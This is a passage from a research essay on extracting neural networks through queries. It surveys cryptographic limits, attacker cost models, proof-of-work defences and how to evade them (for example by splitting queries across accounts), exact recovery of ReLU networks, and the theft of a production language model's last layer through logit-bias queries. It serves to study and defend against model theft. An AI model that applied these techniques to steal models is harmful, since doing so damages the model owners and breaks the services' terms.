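Particular cryptographic assumptions can weaken as new attacks are found. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed an attack on some versions of learning with errors that use lattices (regular grids of points) with extra algebraic structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the attack requires a quantum computer and needs far more computing resources than earlier attacks on current standards. Anthropic found no better attack on the unstructured version, which Chen and colleagues use, so their result still stands.

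The security of older ciphers is less clear. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings from frontier AI*, reported on 2 December that the US National Security Agency wanted an immediate move to newer encryption. Tangermann (2026), in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, notes that, despite the headline, no AI company has publicly announced a way to break RSA. If someone broke RSA, Kearns and Valiant's argument from it would fail, but pseudorandom functions would still exist as long as some one-way function did.

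An owner who relies on a key being hard to compute also has to consider future methods of attack. The agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. An attacker can do the same with a model's answers, because the 148 answers that determine a 128-bit key will still determine it when faster methods arrive.

### Hiding behaviour in a small region

Functional equivalence can be out of reach without any cryptographic assumption. Jagielski and colleagues prove this with networks that return zero everywhere except in one tiny region. The building block is a bump made from three ReLU units:

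$$T(x) = \tfrac{2}{b-a}\left[\max(0,x-a) + \max(0,x-b) - 2\max\left(0,x-\tfrac{a+b}{2}\right)\right].$$

The bump rises from 0 at $a$ to 1 at the midpoint, falls back to 0 at $b$, and is 0 everywhere else. The network adds $k$ bumps, one for each of $k$ inputs, subtracts $k-1$, and returns the result if it is positive. Each bump is at most 1, so the result can be positive only if all $k$ inputs are inside their intervals.

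If each input has $p$ possible values, the owner can choose among $p^k$ regions that don't overlap. A query that returns zero rules out at most one of them, so the attacker may need about $p^k$ queries. With five inputs of 256 values each, that is the 1.1 trillion queries mentioned earlier. Unlimited computing power wouldn't reduce this number, because answers of zero don't reveal where the region is.

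The bound does little to protect an accurate model. If a spam filter had such a region, an attacker who copied the rest of the filter would get wrong answers only on inputs inside the region. If users' inputs were evenly spread and they sent a million a day, one would land there about every 3,000 years. Real inputs aren't evenly spread, and the owner could put the region where more of them fall. But if 1 percent of users' inputs fall inside it, an attacker who sends 300 ordinary inputs has a 95 percent chance of finding it. So a region can stay hidden from this attacker only if users' inputs fall there too rarely to affect a copy's accuracy much. A pseudorandom function is different because its answers are unpredictable on ordinary inputs too.

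The region missing from the copy can still matter to someone who wants to know everything a model might do, such as an attacker looking for a secret input that gets any message past the filter. Even someone with both models' parameters might be unable to tell whether the copy is complete. Jagielski and colleagues prove that checking whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. They construct a network that returns a non-zero value only if some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. Deciding whether this network differs from one that always returns zero means deciding whether such numbers exist, and no efficient general method for that is known.

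### Functions that people sell

The main objection to the cryptographic counterexample is that people rarely pay for random-looking answers. They pay for models trained on data, and training works only on learnable functions. An owner who trained a model on labelled examples of a pseudorandom function would get nothing useful, for the same reason that an attacker wouldn't. So the argument from usefulness may still hold for the models people buy. The theorems in the table are consistent with this, because they rule out an efficient method that copies every network of a certain kind, but not one that copies every network anybody has trained.

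Owners may have more than labelled examples, and the clearest case is a secret key. A bank's server can check the three-digit security code on a payment card by using a key to compute the right code from the card number and expiry date. Shops need the server's answers to be accurate, but even a million of them wouldn't help an attacker find the code for a new card any better than guessing, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. So a useful service can keep its function secret, although nobody trained this function on examples.

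Adding a key to a trained model protects only the answers that depend on the key. Suppose a share $s$ of users' inputs have such answers, and the attacker can learn the rest. By guessing "yes" or "no" at random on the protected inputs, the attacker gets a copy that is right on a share $1 - s/2$ of all inputs. If $s$ is 1 percent, the copy is 99.5 percent accurate. To limit the copy to 75 percent accuracy, the owner would need half of all correct answers to depend on the key. In a task such as spam filtering, the correct answers depend on the emails, so making the filter's answers depend on a key would only add errors.

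A model can also be harder to copy if it uses private data. A lender might receive an applicant's name, look up their repayment record in its own database, and return a decision based on the record. An attacker may learn the rule that turns records into decisions but doesn't have the records. If there are a million customers and each has one relevant yes-or-no fact that nothing else predicts, 10,000 queries reveal 1 percent of those facts and nothing about the rest. This protection needs no cryptographic assumption, but it protects the database more than the trained model, because a rival with similar records could use a copy of the rule.

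An owner might also have training data that records intermediate steps as well as final answers. For example, a factory process might have several stages, each described exactly by a layer of ReLU units, with sensors that record every unit's output. When a unit's output is positive, it is a linear function of the previous stage's $d$ outputs, so $d+1$ independent recordings of positive outputs determine the unit's weights, as in linear regression. The owner can recover the whole network this way, one layer at a time. Customers see only the output of the final stage. If the network happened to compute one of Chen and colleagues' hard functions, no efficient attacker could copy it from those answers, although there is no particular reason to expect a factory process to compute a pseudorandom function. So an owner's success in learning a function doesn't guarantee that an attacker can learn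 it from the served model.

The case would be stronger with a proof that an accurate model for a natural task, such as filtering spam or reading scans, is hard to copy. None of the theorems above provides one. Such a proof would have to show that any efficient way of copying the model also breaks an accepted assumption. This is possible for RSA decryption because a formula defines the function. Spam is a matter of people's judgment, and no formula describes the emails they receive, so a proof has nothing exact to start from. The proof would also have to limit what the attacker can learn elsewhere, since someone with enough labelled emails can match the filter's accuracy without querying it.

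A more modest guarantee covers only certain attackers. *Model Privacy* (2025), which develops a statistical theory of extraction and defence, compares defences against several learning methods that an attacker might use, including polynomial regression and a method that predicts from the most similar past examples. Such results can apply to more ordinary models, but they don't show how well an attacker using a different method would do.

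### Why obfuscation doesn't prevent copying

Program obfuscation aims for a different kind of secrecy by rewriting a program so that it behaves as before but nobody can understand how it works. Jagielski and colleagues mention it as an unrealised way to protect a model's parameters. The owner would release the rewritten program and let people run it as often as they liked.

In 2001, Barak and colleagues defined the ideal precisely: the rewritten program should let someone efficiently work out only what they could also efficiently work out by querying the function. They proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. The core of the proof uses two programs. One returns a secret value on a single secret input and zero on everything else. The other takes a program as its input, runs it on that secret input, and returns 1 if the result is the secret value. Someone who has both programs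 can feed the first to the second and get 1, no matter how thoroughly an obfuscator has scrambled them. Someone limited to queries would have to guess the secret input, so they can't tell the first program from one that always returns zero.

Even an ideal obfuscator would not prevent extraction. It hides everything about a program except the function it computes, which is what most attackers want. Anyone who receives the obfuscated program has a functionally equivalent copy and never has to pay for another answer. If the program computes a pseudorandom function, keeping it on a server protects far more, because customers can't compute even one new answer for themselves.

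Another approach, secure multiparty computation, keeps the model with its owner. The owner and the customer compute each answer together, without the owner revealing the parameters or the customer revealing the input. But the customer receives the answer, so $d+1$ queries can still recover every parameter of a linear regression with $d$ features.

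## The case that the question is one of price

Most commercial models are probably harder to copy than a linear regression and easier than a pseudorandom function. Someone with enough money could copy them but may have no good reason to. On the third view, an accurate model reveals "enough" only if copying it costs less than getting an equally good model, or the same answers, some other way.

### The attacker's condition

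Suppose an attack takes $q$ queries at a price of $p$ each. It makes financial sense if

$$qp + D + T + R < \min(B, U).$$

On the left, $D$ is the cost of collecting inputs to send, and $T$ is the cost of training the copy, including staff. $R$ is the expected loss from being cut off, which is the chance that the owner closes the account times what the attacker would then lose. On the right, $B$ is the cost of building an equally good model independently, and $U$ is what the owner would charge for all the answers the attacker will ever need.

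For small users, $U$ settles the matter. Someone who needs only 10,000 answers gains nothing from an attack that takes 45,000 queries.

For large users, the comparison is usually with $B$. A rival who builds a model independently also has to collect inputs and train a network, and must buy $m$ labels at a price of $\ell$ each, so $B = D + T + m\ell$. If $D$ and $T$ are the same for the rival and the attacker, they cancel, and the condition becomes

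$$qp + R < m\ell .$$

The attacker then saves only on labels. Copying saves more if each of the served model's answers carries more information than an ordinary label, because $q$ can then be smaller than $m$. It also saves more if the attacker can use cheaper inputs than the rival needs.

The risk of being cut off may not add much to the price of copying a model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Caliber* that heavy legitimate use can look like copying, so providers are cautious about blocking accounts and let some attackers through.

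The cost of building a model independently varies widely. Wang and colleagues cite 30.84 million GPU hours (hours of work by one training chip) for Llama 3 405B, a large language model from Meta. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $62 million. But Meta lets people download the model's parameters, so a rival satisfied with that quality doesn't need to train a model or copy one. Copying is a greater threat to an owner whose model is clearly better than any free one.

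### What the served model contributes

Extraction research has often assumed that attackers save on collecting data as well as on labelling it. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* tested this assumption on five main datasets. It varied how much data the attacker had from the owner's training distribution, and compared copies trained on the served model's soft labels, its hard labels and the true labels. The comparison with true labels matters because a rival could pay people to provide them.

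The attacker's own data mattered more than anything else, including the method of choosing queries. Soft labels improved the copy by roughly 4 percent when the attacker had little data, but the gain disappeared when data was plentiful. This is probably because soft labels show how classes resemble each other. If a photograph of a cat gets 20 percent for "dog" and almost nothing for "truck", the attacker learns that cats look more like dogs than like trucks. An attacker with thousands of photographs can learn this from the photographs themselves.

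*Beyond Labeling Oracles* concludes that the served model often acts as a labelling service. The attacker brings the inputs, the computing power and the expertise, and gets labels that people could have supplied. This is consistent with the argument that accurate answers are training data, but it suggests that they may be worth no more than training data a rival can buy elsewhere.

The paper also gives a break-even example for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and assumes that 5 percent of the data is enough to make a copy. Its own experiments suggest that this assumption is too favourable to the attacker. Even with 10 percent of the data, the copy classified 79.21 percent of images correctly, compared with 95.54 percent for the original.

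Later work supports the finding about data but weakens the conclusion about cost. The copies that Oliynyk and colleagues made also depended heavily on the attacker's images, but suitable images may be easy to find. In *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024) copied a CIFAR-10 classifier by querying it with photographs from ImageNet instead of CIFAR-10 images. They used a small language model to compare the two datasets' category names, and drew more queries from the ImageNet categories whose names were similar to those in CIFAR-10. With 100,000 queries, the copy was 94.37 percent accurate, against 94.97 percent for the original.

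Zhu and colleagues also made each soft label more useful for training a copy. A confident classifier might give a photograph probabilities of 99.8, 0.15 and 0.05 percent for three classes, and a copy trained on those numbers learns little beyond the top class. The attacker can take the square root of each probability and rescale the results to add up to 100 percent, which gives about 94.2, 3.7 and 2.1 and lets the smaller probabilities influence training more. Zhu and colleagues used the hundredth and thousandth roots, which bring the probabilities much closer together. The method requires soft labels but no extra queries.

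Their attack was less successful on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, where the copy reached 72.31 percent and the original 77.33. ImageNet is also an unusually good source for both tasks because it has many photographs of animals and vehicles. It would be of little use to an attacker copying a model that reads bone scans. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that copying can work with badly matched inputs and few queries, but it requires only that the copy recover "meaningful functional behavior", a far lower standard than near-equal accuracy.

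Free photographs lower the cost of copying a model, but they also lower the cost for an honest rival training its own, especially if they come with labels, as ImageNet's do. Showing that the served model saved the attacker money would require comparing the copy with a network trained on the same photographs and their public labels.

### Why the attacker wants a copy

*In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) advises researchers to ask why someone would want a copy. It distinguishes theft, in which the attacker wants the model's abilities without paying for them, from reconnaissance, in which the attacker uses the copy to prepare another attack.

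A thief compares the cost of copying a model with the cost of getting labels elsewhere, and the difference depends heavily on the task. Almost anyone can label everyday photographs like those in CIFAR-10. Suppose people charge 1 cent per photograph and the served model costs a tenth of a cent per query. For 45,000 photographs, the thief pays $45 instead of $450. The $405 saved would barely cover a few hours of a skilled engineer's time, and the copy may be slightly worse than a model trained on the true labels, so copying such a classifier is hardly worth the trouble.

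*Beyond Labeling Oracles* treats medical data as an exception. Suppose a specialist charges $5 to label a scan and an answer from the served model costs $1. A hospital group that already has 45,000 unlabelled scans would pay $225,000 for the specialist's labels or $45,000 for the model's answers, so copying saves it $180,000. A company with no scans might spend more collecting them than it would save on labels.

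Jagielski and Papernot recommend that a thief with many unlabelled inputs use semi-supervised learning, which trains on labelled and unlabelled inputs together. The thief can then query a small fraction of the inputs and still learn from the rest. If the hospital group needed answers for only 9,000 of its scans, it would pay $9,000. An honest rival could use the same method and buy fewer labels, so the saving from copying would shrink too.

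An attacker doing reconnaissance needs to know how this particular model behaves, so building a model independently is a poor substitute for copying it. Jagielski and Papernot describe running an owner's training procedure twice and getting two different networks, because training starts from random numbers and the chips introduce small variations. So even someone who knew everything about the training would not get the same model by repeating it.

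Without a copy, this attacker would have to carry out the whole attack on the served model. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query, reconstructing the faces that Tramèr and colleagues recovered would have cost about $80 that way, compared with about $4 using a copy. Both sums are trivial, but a copy also lets the attacker do most of the work where the owner can't notice it.

### Making attackers do more work

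If copying is a matter of price, an owner can try to raise the price for attackers while keeping it low for everyone else. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proposes making every user solve a computing puzzle before reading an answer. The answers stay the same, but the puzzles get harder for users whose queries seem to reveal more about the model than usual.

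To estimate how much a query reveals, the owner borrows a method from differential privacy, a field that measures how much an output depends on any one person's data. The owner trains many models on separate parts of the training data and has them vote on the answer to each query. If nearly all of them agree, no single part of the data decided the result, so the answer reveals little. If the vote is close, one part could have changed the result, so the answer reveals more.

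The calculation adds random noise to the vote counts and estimates the chance that the noise changes the winner:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\ne i^*}\mathrm{erfc}\left(\frac{n_{i^*}-n_i}{2\sigma}\right).$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of votes for class $i$, $i^*$ is the winning class, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. As the winner's lead grows, erfc falls quickly towards zero. For CIFAR-10, Dziedzic and colleagues used 50 teachers and $\sigma = 2$. A vote of 26 to 24 then gives a chance of about 24 percent, and a vote of 30 to 20 gives about 0.02 percent. A smaller chance means a lower privacy cost. Inputs unlike the training data tend to split the teachers' votes, so an attacker who sends them accumulates privacy cost faster.

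The owner then compares each user's total privacy cost with the total expected from an ordinary user after the same number of queries. If the difference is $x$, the puzzle should take time $a^x$, where $a$ is slightly more than 1, so the work grows exponentially with the difference.

For the puzzle, the server sends a string of characters, and the user must find an ending that makes the string's hash begin with $k$ zeros. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string of bits that looks random, so the user has to try endings until one works. On average this takes $2^k$ tries, or about a thousand for 10 zeros and a million for 20. The server can check the answer by computing one hash.

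Dziedzic and colleagues tested the defence on four datasets and report that privacy cost built up to seven times faster in attacks than in ordinary use. Attackers had to do up to 100 times more work, while ordinary users waited less than twice as long. Some individual results exceeded that 100-fold increase. The table gives their results for a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.6 percent accuracy. The last column gives the accuracy of a copy trained on the answers.

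| Queries | Seconds without puzzles | Seconds with puzzles | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, sent by an ordinary user | 148 | 182 | 65.7% |
| 8,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, sent by an attacker using semi-supervised learning | 132 | 163 | 91.7% |
| 30,000 CIFAR-100 photographs | 494 | 86,185 | 87.8% |
| 20 million generated images | 322,000 | 2,950,000 | 87.2% |

The attacker with CIFAR-100 photographs waited 174 times longer. But the attacker who made the best copy waited only 24 percent longer, about the same increase as for the ordinary user, because both sent the same kind of photograph. The privacy cost depends on the queries, and these queries gave no sign of what the sender meant to do with the answers. Dziedzic and colleagues reply that an attacker may be unable to collect such photographs. That may be true, but it means the defence works mainly against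 attackers who lack suitable data. An attacker who has the data and needs only labels, as in the labelling-service view, can get them with little extra delay.

The figure for ordinary users is also optimistic, because the experiments assumed that they send photographs from the same distribution as the training data. A customer with somewhat different photographs could look like an attacker. After 9,000 queries, the total privacy cost was only 18 percent higher for CIFAR-100 photographs than for CIFAR-10 photographs, but the puzzles made the user wait 161 times longer, and an honest customer with such photographs would wait just as long.

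Some attackers might choose unusual inputs to which the defence assigns a low privacy cost. Dziedzic and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the exact privacy cost of every query in advance and sent those with the lowest. The attacker used ImageNet photographs to copy a classifier of house numbers. With a second way of computing privacy cost, the puzzles raised the time from only 219 to 254 seconds, and the copy was 88.3 percent accurate. The same strategy failed on CIFAR-10, where the attack still took 139,208 seconds. Real attackers would not normally know the privacy costs in advance, but the house-number result shows how much less the defence could slow them if they learned to predict those costs.

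An attacker can also spread the queries over many accounts. Suppose one account's excess privacy cost makes its puzzles 1,024 times harder. Because the difficulty grows exponentially with the excess, ten accounts with a tenth of the excess each would face puzzles only twice as hard. The language-model campaigns that Anthropic reported averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the difficulty separately for each query, so that splitting queries across accounts would not make the puzzles easier, but they leave this for future work.

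Even where the puzzles work, they may cost the attacker little money. The 86,185 seconds in the table are about 24 hours on one computer. If the computer costs $1 an hour, the attacker pays $24 on top of $3 for the queries at the Amazon price. A 174-fold increase in waiting time won't deter someone who expects to save thousands of dollars. The owner could set harder puzzles, but ordinary users would wait longer too.

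### Falling costs and shared copies

A price that deters attackers today may not deter them for long. One attack that Zhu and colleagues compared with their own generates artificial images and needs 20 million queries, which would cost $2,000 at the Amazon price. Its copy of their CIFAR-10 classifier was 40.61 percent accurate. Their own method used 100,000 queries, costing $10, and reached 94.37 percent. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) estimates that it also costs under $300 to copy commercial embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The queries cost roughly $88 for OpenAI's model and $68 for Cohere's. The copies started from BERT, a language model that Google had already trained and released, so the estimate leaves out much of the work behind them.

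Owners can calculate how many queries known attacks need, but they usually can't prove that no attack could succeed with fewer. The counting argument given earlier sets a minimum for linear classifiers with hard labels. Wang and colleagues say that finding such a minimum remains an open problem in the setting they study, where the attacker trains a copy on many different inputs.

Customers could pool answers they have already paid for. If 1,000 customers have each had 45 photographs classified, together they hold 45,000 answers. Someone who gathers these answers doesn't have to pay for queries or collect inputs, so $qp$ and $D$ both fall close to zero. No account would look unusual, because every query came from ordinary use. If customers wanted payment for their answers, a buyer could still offer less than the owner charges.

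Sharing the finished copy changes the other side of the condition. One customer might save too little to justify an attack, but 1,000 customers who share a copy can all stop paying for answers, so $U$ becomes the total of their future bills. The cost of building a model independently, $B$, doesn't grow in the same way, because the group could share that model too. Sharing therefore weakens protection that depends on each customer needing few answers, but has much less effect on protection that depends on copying being more expensive than building.

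That comparison holds only if everyone involved wants to save money. A person who copies a model for prestige, or to harm its owner, may accept a loss and then give the copy away. Closing that person's account doesn't stop the people who have downloaded the copy, because they no longer need the owner's server.

Delaying a copy can help the owner if the model soon goes out of date. With puzzles, the attack using 20 million generated images would take about 34 days on one computer. If the owner of a fraud filter replaces it every month, a copy that took that long would arrive too late to show fraudsters exactly what the current filter will miss, although it might still be good enough for a rival that wants its own filter.

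## Are real neural networks easy to recover from queries?

A few queries are enough to copy a linear regression, but no efficient attacker can copy a pseudorandom function. Trained neural networks might behave like either. The most direct test is to try to rebuild one exactly, unit by unit, from its answers. Since 2020, researchers have done this for small networks, mostly ones made of ReLU units. They aim for a copy that is functionally equivalent or close to it, because no attacker can recover a ReLU network's exact parameters.

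### How bends reveal a network's units

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its graph consists of flat pieces that meet at bends, and each bend marks where a unit switches on or off. The simplest example has one input and one hidden unit:

$$f(x) = 3\max(0, 2x-4).$$

An attacker who queries 0, 1, 5 and 6 gets 0, 0, 18 and 24. The first two answers fit the line $y = 0$, the last two fit $y = 6x - 12$, and these lines meet at $x = 2$. If there is a single bend between 1 and 5, it must be at 2, and the network should return 0 there. A fifth query confirms that it does. The slope beyond the bend is 6, so the attacker writes down

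$$6\max(0, x-2),$$

which is the same function as the original. As in the earlier ReLU example, the factors 3 and 2 remain unknown.

With two inputs, the bend is a line instead of a point. Suppose the network computes $3\max(0, 2x+y-4)$ and the attacker has found the point $(2,0)$ on the bend. Crossing the bend there changes the slope by 6 in the $x$ direction and by 3 in the $y$ direction. The unit's weights are therefore in the ratio 2 to 1. The unit's input must be zero at $(2,0)$, so if the weights are taken to be 2 and 1, the constant is $-4$.

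Larger networks have many units, but usually only one switches at a given bend. The others contribute the same slope on both sides, so they cancel when the attacker subtracts one side's slope from the other's.

The comparison shows where a unit switches, but not on which side of that point it is active. Researchers call this side the unit's sign. For example, $\max(0, x-2)$ and $\max(0, 2-x)$ both bend at 2, and the slope rises by 1 there in both. They differ only by the straight line $x-2$, which other units could supply. The attacker needs the sign of every unit in a layer, because one wrong sign usually ruins the recovery of the next layer.

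Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can compute what it passes to the second and repeat the procedure. This is harder because the attacker can't choose the second layer's inputs freely. For any query, about half of the first layer's units typically return zero, and the query then gives no information about the second-layer weights attached to those units. The attacker has to find several points on the same second-layer unit's bend and combine the partial results.

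### Exact recovery from raw scores

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, used this method to copy a network that recognises handwritten digits. It had 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 units, and about 100,000 parameters. The attack took about 3 million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's output was always within about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ of the original's. At the Amazon price, the queries would cost about $300.

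The attack depended on favourable conditions. The attacker knew how many layers the network had and how many units were in each, could send any numbers as input, and saw the raw output. The network also computed with 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits. For deeper networks, Carlini and colleagues had no efficient general method for finding the signs, so they tried every combination. A layer of 20 units has about a million combinations, while a layer of 256 has about $10^{77}$.

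In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) replaced this search with polynomial-time methods. The main one starts at a point on a unit's bend and nudges the input in opposite directions. The unit passes the change on to the output when it is active and blocks it when it is inactive. Other units create noise, so the attacker repeats the test at about 200 points and takes the more common result.

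One experiment tested the sign methods on a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.25 million parameters. With raw scores and 64-bit arithmetic, finding the signs took about 30 minutes on a 256-core computer. The first two layers needed 257 queries each, and the middle layers, where every unit required its own set of bend points, needed many more. But the experiment assumed that an earlier step had recovered every unit's weights up to sign.

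That earlier step turned out to be harder. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier attacks could barely get past the third hidden layer. On a network with eight layers of 16 units, a 2024 attack by Foerster and colleagues ran for 36 hours and recovered only 6 of the 16 units in the fourth layer, although it started with the first three layers exactly right.

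Liu and colleagues found two problems with the attack. In deeper layers, the attacker's equations were often not independent, so solving them gave wrong weights. The attack also incorrectly treated bends from later layers as bends in the layer being recovered. After correcting both problems, they carried out complete attacks, from queries to copy, on two networks, each with eight hidden layers of eight units. They used an ordinary desktop processor and kept the earlier assumptions about architecture, precision and raw outputs.

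| Network | Queries | Time | Weights recovered | Share of inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 297 million | 1.8 hours | 99.7% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 933 million | 19.5 hours | 99.9% | 73.5% |

The percentages of weights exclude weights that can't affect the output. An input is covered if the network's answer to it doesn't depend on any missing weight. Few weights were missing, but some affected the network's answers to many inputs. The test inputs were random points in a very large box, not photographs, so coverage doesn't show how well the copies would do on users' images.

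Deeper networks took far more queries per parameter to copy. The 2020 attack used about 30 queries per parameter, while copying the handwritten-digit network in the table, which has 6,793 parameters, took about 44,000 per parameter. At the Amazon price, those queries would cost about $30,000, for a network small enough to train on a laptop. When Liu and colleagues tried the complete attack on a network with 16 units per layer, the attack stopped at the seventh layer.

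### Exact recovery from hard labels

All these attacks require numerical outputs, and in 2020 Carlini and colleagues noted that returning only the label would defeat theirs. But labels alone also reveal bends. Suppose a service answers "yes" if $y$ is greater than $3\max(0, 2x-4)$, and "no" otherwise. The boundary between the two labels is flat up to $x = 2$ and then rises with slope 6. An attacker can find the boundary's height at any $x$ by repeatedly halving the range of possible heights, and 30 queries narrow a range of width 100 to a width of about one ten-millionth. The heights at $x = 0, 1, 5$ and $6$ reveal the bend as before, but finding them takes 120 queries instead of four.

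In a larger network, the boundary between "dog" and "cat" is flat until it meets a unit's bend, where it changes direction. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presented the first attack on ReLU networks that uses only labels, but finding the signs took exponential time. A few weeks later, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) described a method that follows the boundary from bend to bend and runs in polynomial time.

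One extraction method was tested on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 935,370 parameters and four hidden layers. Recovering the weights up to sign took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine, and recovering the signs took another 8.5 hours. The test covered the method's parts rather than a complete attack. The program calculated slopes from the network's own parameters instead of estimating them with queries, so the test doesn't show how many queries a real attack would need. It also assumed that the attacker had recovered all earlier layers exactly. The reported time excludes sorting about a million points by the unit they belong to, which would take weeks with the simplest approach.

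The claim of polynomial time also depends on the attacker finding every unit's bend. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) tested this on trained networks 20 layers deep, with 256 units per hidden layer. Some units in the deeper layers were active for almost every input, and the chance of seeing one switch off fell exponentially with depth. Missing even one such unit causes errors in recovering later layers. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found no always-active units in their trained eight-layer network, so the problem may depend on depth and training.

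Ito and colleagues also found a way around this problem. A unit that is always active passes on a weighted sum of its inputs, which affects the bends of units in the next layer. The attacker can use those bends to recover the unit's effect. The copy is then right except on inputs that switch the unit off. If one random input in a billion does this, an attacker sending random inputs would pay about $100,000 to see it once, but a copy that ignores it would be wrong on only about one in a billion inputs of the same kind.

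Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, completed the first attack on trained deep networks that uses only hard labels. Their method finds signs by comparing the directions of the boundary on either side of each bend. The attacker already has these directions from the previous step, so finding the signs needs no further queries. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 units, and the copies matched the originals' labels on more than 98 percent of 100,000 random inputs.

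| Attack | Hidden layers | Answers | What the experiment took as given, besides the architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | 1 of 128 units | Raw scores | Nothing |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues, 2023 | 8 of 256 | Raw scores | All weights up to sign |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | 3 of 256 and 1 of 64 | Hard labels | Earlier layers, slopes, and which points belong together |
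| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | 8 of 8 | Raw scores | Nothing |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | 4 or 6 of 16 | Hard labels | Nothing |

The headline figures of around a million parameters come from experiments in which the researchers supplied part of the answer. In the complete attacks, no network had more than 128 hidden units.

### Rounded numbers and other designs

Most attacks of this kind assume 64-bit arithmetic, but many commercial models use 16-bit numbers to save time and memory. Rounding hides small changes in the output. In the one-unit example, $f(4) = 12$ and $f(4.0001) = 12.0006$. The standard 16-bit format has no number between 12 and about 12.008, so both queries return 12 and the slope appears to be zero. An attacker could take larger steps, but in a big network each one may cross several bends.

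Small errors also grow from layer to layer. In the 2020 attack, an error of about $10^{-6}$ in the first layer became $10^{-4}$ in the second. This prevented recovery of the third layer until Carlini and colleagues added a step to refine the weights. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) argues that attacks of this kind don't apply to its larger image networks, which use 16-bit arithmetic.

The type of unit matters too. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues considered piecewise linearity the only assumption essential to their attack. Later work covers more types. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) studies a variant of ReLU with an adjustable slope for negative inputs, and *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) studies units whose output curves smoothly instead of bending sharply. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture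 and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses image networks whose architecture the attacker doesn't know.

Some variants of ReLU may be easier to attack than ReLU itself. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) gave their attack privileged access to a network's internal values. In the deepest hidden layer of their largest artificial network, the attack recovered no units when the network used ReLU, but between 51 and 57 when it used leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative inputs instead of replacing them with zero. This is consistent with the idea that zeros hide the deeper weights.

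Current language models are transformers, which are stacks of many blocks. Each block has an attention part, which combines information from different positions in the text, and a feed-forward part similar to the networks above. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that an attacker can recover attention weights in a simplified setting, but states that the result has no immediate practical implications.

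*Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (3 December 2026) describes an attack that recovers working parameters for one complete block, and its behaviour at precisions from 64-bit down to 16-bit. This weakens the argument that low precision is a barrier in itself. But the attacker queries the block directly. Someone attacking a commercial model can send only text, which doesn't allow arbitrarily small changes to the input, and sees an answer that has passed through every block.

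### The last layer of a language model

Attackers have recovered part of a commercial language model by working backward from its output. A language model divides text into tokens, or words and pieces of words. To choose the next token, it computes a list of hidden numbers and multiplies it by a matrix, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. There are far more tokens than hidden numbers, so the scores can't all vary independently.

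Suppose a model has three tokens and one hidden number $h$, and computes the scores $2h$, $-h$ and $3h$. One query might return $(4, -2, 6)$ and another $(-2, 1, -3)$. Every answer is a multiple of $(2, -1, 3)$, so the attacker learns that there is one hidden number and that the entries of the matrix that turns it into scores are in this ratio. With 1,024 hidden numbers, the attacker collects lists of scores until every new list is a combination of 1,024 earlier ones. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains how a standard matrix calculation then recovers the matrix, up to a change of coordinates that the scores can't reveal.

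Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered this matrix for two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They found that ada had 1,024 hidden numbers and babbage had 2,048, figures OpenAI had not disclosed. If ada's vocabulary had 50,000 tokens, its matrix would contain about 51 million entries. They also found how many hidden numbers gpt-3.5-turbo had, then a much more widely used model, and estimated that recovering its whole matrix would cost less than $2,000 in queries.

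OpenAI's service showed probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it let users raise the score of any token. An attacker could work out all the scores by raising one token's score after another. OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder after Carlini and colleagues told them about it.

The last layer is of little use without the rest of the model, because it needs the hidden numbers that earlier layers compute. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* finds that the scores can reveal the size of a narrow layer beneath the last one, but this is far from a full list of that layer's weights.

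### Language models with low logit rank

An attacker may be able to copy a language model's behaviour without recovering its layers. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) studied large tables of a model's scores. Each row stands for a prompt and each column for a possible response, and the entries are the scores the model gives when that response follows that prompt. The table has rank $d$ if every row is a weighted sum of the same $d$ rows. A model has low logit rank if $d$ is small compared with the size of the table.

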